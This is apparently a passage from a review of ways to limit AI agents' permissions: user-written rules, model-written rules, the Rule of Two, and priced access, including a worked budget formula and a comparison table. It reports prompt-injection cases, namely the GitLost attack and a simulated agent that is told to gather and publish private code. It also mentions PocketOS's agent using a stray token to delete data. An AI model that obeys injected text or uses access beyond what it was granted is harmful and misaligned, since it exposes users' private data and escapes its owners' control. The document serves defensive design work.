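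|---|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A model, then the user | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The user's own rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The participants who wrote rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. The difference from the first group remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference from the second did not. Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision until the assistant requested approval, and they usually gave it. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants had individually approved 133.

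Participants who chose "never" were not asked, so the rest of their group looks more permissive than the whole group was. That can't explain the whole result, because when everyone is counted, the assistant still read private messages for 19 of the 35 rule-writers (54%), compared with 12 of the 34 people who decided every action (35%). Perhaps writing a rule that says "ask" makes people feel they have already dealt with the risk, but the study can't confirm this because it compared whole designs.

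Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned task didn't call for it, even if the participant was happy with it. Every rule-writer the assistant asked about calling the airport to confirm a flight said yes, which may have been sensible. No real money or messages were at stake, and Yan recruited some of the rule-writers after random assignment had ended. The study is therefore better evidence that people avoid firm rules than that their rules cause harm.

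A working version would also have to sort tools into the user's categories. Yan built one with Claude Sonnet 5, and in a simulation a "never" rule failed to block 14% of the tools it should have. Most of these were high-confidence errors, so sending uncertain cases to the user lowered the figure only to 11%.

People will probably need to correct their rules as they see how an agent behaves. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems plus five commercial agents, reports that most of the commercial agents let users change or withdraw a permission after granting it, but few of the research systems do.

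### Rules that models write

An agent could instead draft its own limits before starting work. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (2026) introduces AuthBench, a benchmark of 120 realistic command-line tasks. A model receives the task and a view of the computer, and lists the files that the agent may read, change or run. People reviewed the correct permissions for each task. Automatic checks then test whether the model's list allows the task to be completed and whether it allows an attack to succeed.

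According to a machine-written summary on Pulse Augur, leading models often granted too many permissions and also left out crucial ones. When a policy contains both errors, telling the model to be stricter might reduce the excess permissions but could make the omissions worse. In the paper's remedy, the model drafts a broad policy first and then tightens it, which reportedly improved both task success and security.

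Zhu and colleagues gave models an easier version of this job. Each model received a finished plan and a table showing which scopes allowed which operations, and had to choose the smallest sufficient set of scopes. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched MiniScope's answer 70–83% of the time. Two open models, Qwen3-30B and Llama-3.1-70B, did so 20–34% of the time. On tasks that involved several applications, GPT-5's choices allowed 1.12 times as many operations as MiniScope's on average, and Qwen3's allowed 2.19 times as many.

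Newer models would probably do better, but there is little reason to use a model for this step. Once the plan is known, the solver computes the exact answer almost instantly, whereas GPT-5 cost about six cents per request on tasks that spanned several applications. A model is more useful earlier, for turning an informal request into a plan, a step that no solver can check.

### Forbidding dangerous combinations

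Meta's Agents Rule of Two doesn't require anyone to predict what a task needs. Under this rule, an agent should not freely combine three things in one session:

- text from untrusted sources
- sensitive data
- the power to change things or communicate outside

Any two are acceptable. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but it also covers changes that send nothing out, such as deleting a file.

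The agent in the GitLost attack had all three, so the rule would have forbidden that setup no matter how persuasive the stranger's wording was. The argument for the rule is based mainly on attacks like this one, not on measurements of how much useful work the rule prevents.

This restriction does prevent some legitimate tasks. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of moving private code to a public repository. Suppose someone requests a feature in a public issue, a company has already written that feature for its own use, and a developer tells an agent to publish the code. The agent reads the issue, which is untrusted text, and then opens the private repository, which is sensitive. After that, it can't write to the public repository, even though the developer asked it to.

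Starting a new session doesn't help if the agent reads the same issue and code again. Closing the private repository first doesn't help either, because the agent still has the code in its context. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that the owner approve the single write. Alternatively, a trusted process could clean the code and pass it to a separate session that has never seen the private repository.

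The rule also depends on developers labeling tools correctly. If a developer overlooks that a tool can contact outside servers, the agent may still end up with all three. The rule does little to prevent accidents, either. To cause one, PocketOS's agent needed only access to a sensitive system and the power to change it.

### Charging for access

Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, which combines a ban of this kind with a price on other extra permissions. An agent starts with a small, free baseline of permissions and can request more within an outer limit set by its owner. A ceiling forbids some operations and combinations at any price, including the combination of all three in Meta's rule. Each extra permission is a lease that expires, and the agent pays for it from a budget that gradually refills. If the budget runs out, the agent drops back to its baseline.

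The principle is older than AI agents. In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, proposed giving intelligence staff tokens to spend on risky access. The new part is showing the agent, while it plans, how much risk its actions and access carry, so that it can choose a less risky action or give up access it no longer needs.

The cost per minute is *s* × (*h*₁*w*₁ + *h*₂*w*₂ + …), with one term for each extra permission the agent holds.

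- *w* is the power of the permission. Reading counts as 1, writing as 3 and administration as 9.
- *h* makes repeated requests more expensive. It is 1 for the first request. In the paper's example, each earlier request adds up to 0.25, and that addition halves every 30 minutes.
- *s* rises as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination. It equals 1/(1 − *φ*), where *φ* is the share of the combination that the session already has. With one of the three things in Meta's rule, *s* is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The ceiling refuses the third.

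Parkinson and colleagues apply this to a coding agent that has to fix a failing build in a public repository. Its baseline lets it read the repository's public issues, so its session already includes untrusted text. The agent first asks to read the code, and six minutes later it asks for write access, which adds the power to change things. For the second request, *h* is 1 + 0.25 × 2^(−6/30), or about 1.22.

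| Extra access held | *s* | Sum of *h* × *w* | Cost per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 1.5 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1.5 |
| Read and write | 3 | 1 × 1 + 1.22 × 3 = 4.66 | 14 |

The agent finishes after another six minutes and gives up both permissions. It has used 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 of its 600 budget units. If it had asked for both permissions at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, it would have used 20 × 3 × (1 + 3) = 240 units and held write access for more than three times as long.

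In a second example, the agent follows a malicious instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. It requests access to one private repository a minute, and the budget required for each rises until the agent doesn't have enough left for a ninth. The owner then receives a single request, which grows to cover 22 repositories, although the task was only to summarize some issues. Ten minutes later the budget runs out and the agent loses access to all eight repositories. It never publishes anything, because the ceiling forbids publishing regardless of the budget.

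The ceiling is the essential safeguard. Deducting from the budget by the minute does little to prevent copying, since an agent can read a whole repository in seconds. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that irreversible actions be placed under the ceiling or require approval each time. An attacker could also deliberately use up the budget to block legitimate work.

Nobody has tested elastic least privilege. The examples come from a short simulation whose parameters Parkinson and colleagues chose to illustrate the idea, and it is unknown whether agents would respond to the prices as they do in the simulation. The nearest evidence is an experiment in which Parkinson and colleagues added privilege notes to tool descriptions. These notes often only delayed the use of powerful tools. However, the notes showed fixed costs and the agents had no budget, so the result doesn't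 settle how agents would behave under an enforced budget.

### Refusals, effort and ambiguity

The table compares the approaches using the limited evidence available.

| Approach | Wrongful refusals | Effort for the user | Ambiguous requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | few in benchmarks | approve 6% of policy changes | a model's guess becomes the rule |
| MiniScope | no direct measurement | confirm 18–60% of requests in a simulation | permissions fit the agent's interpretation |
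| User-written rules | few in a simulated day | write four rules, then answer 11 requests for 18 actions | the user mostly decides case by case |
| Model-written rules | models omit crucial permissions | little, unless someone reviews the rules | a model's guess becomes the rule |
| Forbidden combinations | some useful tasks blocked outright | approve exceptions | the same limits apply however a user words the request |
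| Priced access | untested | untested | untested |

The refusal figures come from very different tests, so they don't support a ranking. They may also depend on the agent. *Permission Denied* (2026) ran 12 coding agents under increasingly strict security policies and found that the effect on performance and cost varied by model. If a company switches models, a policy that caused no trouble with the old model might therefore stop the new one from doing its work.

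Forbidding combinations is the most dependable approach for ambiguous requests because it doesn't depend on the request. But this also means it treats a task that needs all three ingredients the same as an attack that exploits them, and it leaves many unnecessary permissions in place. Request-based policies can remove these, so the two approaches complement each other. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes combining them in companies. An agent's role would set the most permissions it could ever hold, a classifier would narrow them for each task, and company policy would forbid certain combinations.

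All these systems control only the access that passes through them. Parkinson and colleagues call this their most demanding assumption. A system that issued credentials to PocketOS's agent would have had no record of the stray token the agent found, and a budget would not have counted the deletion.
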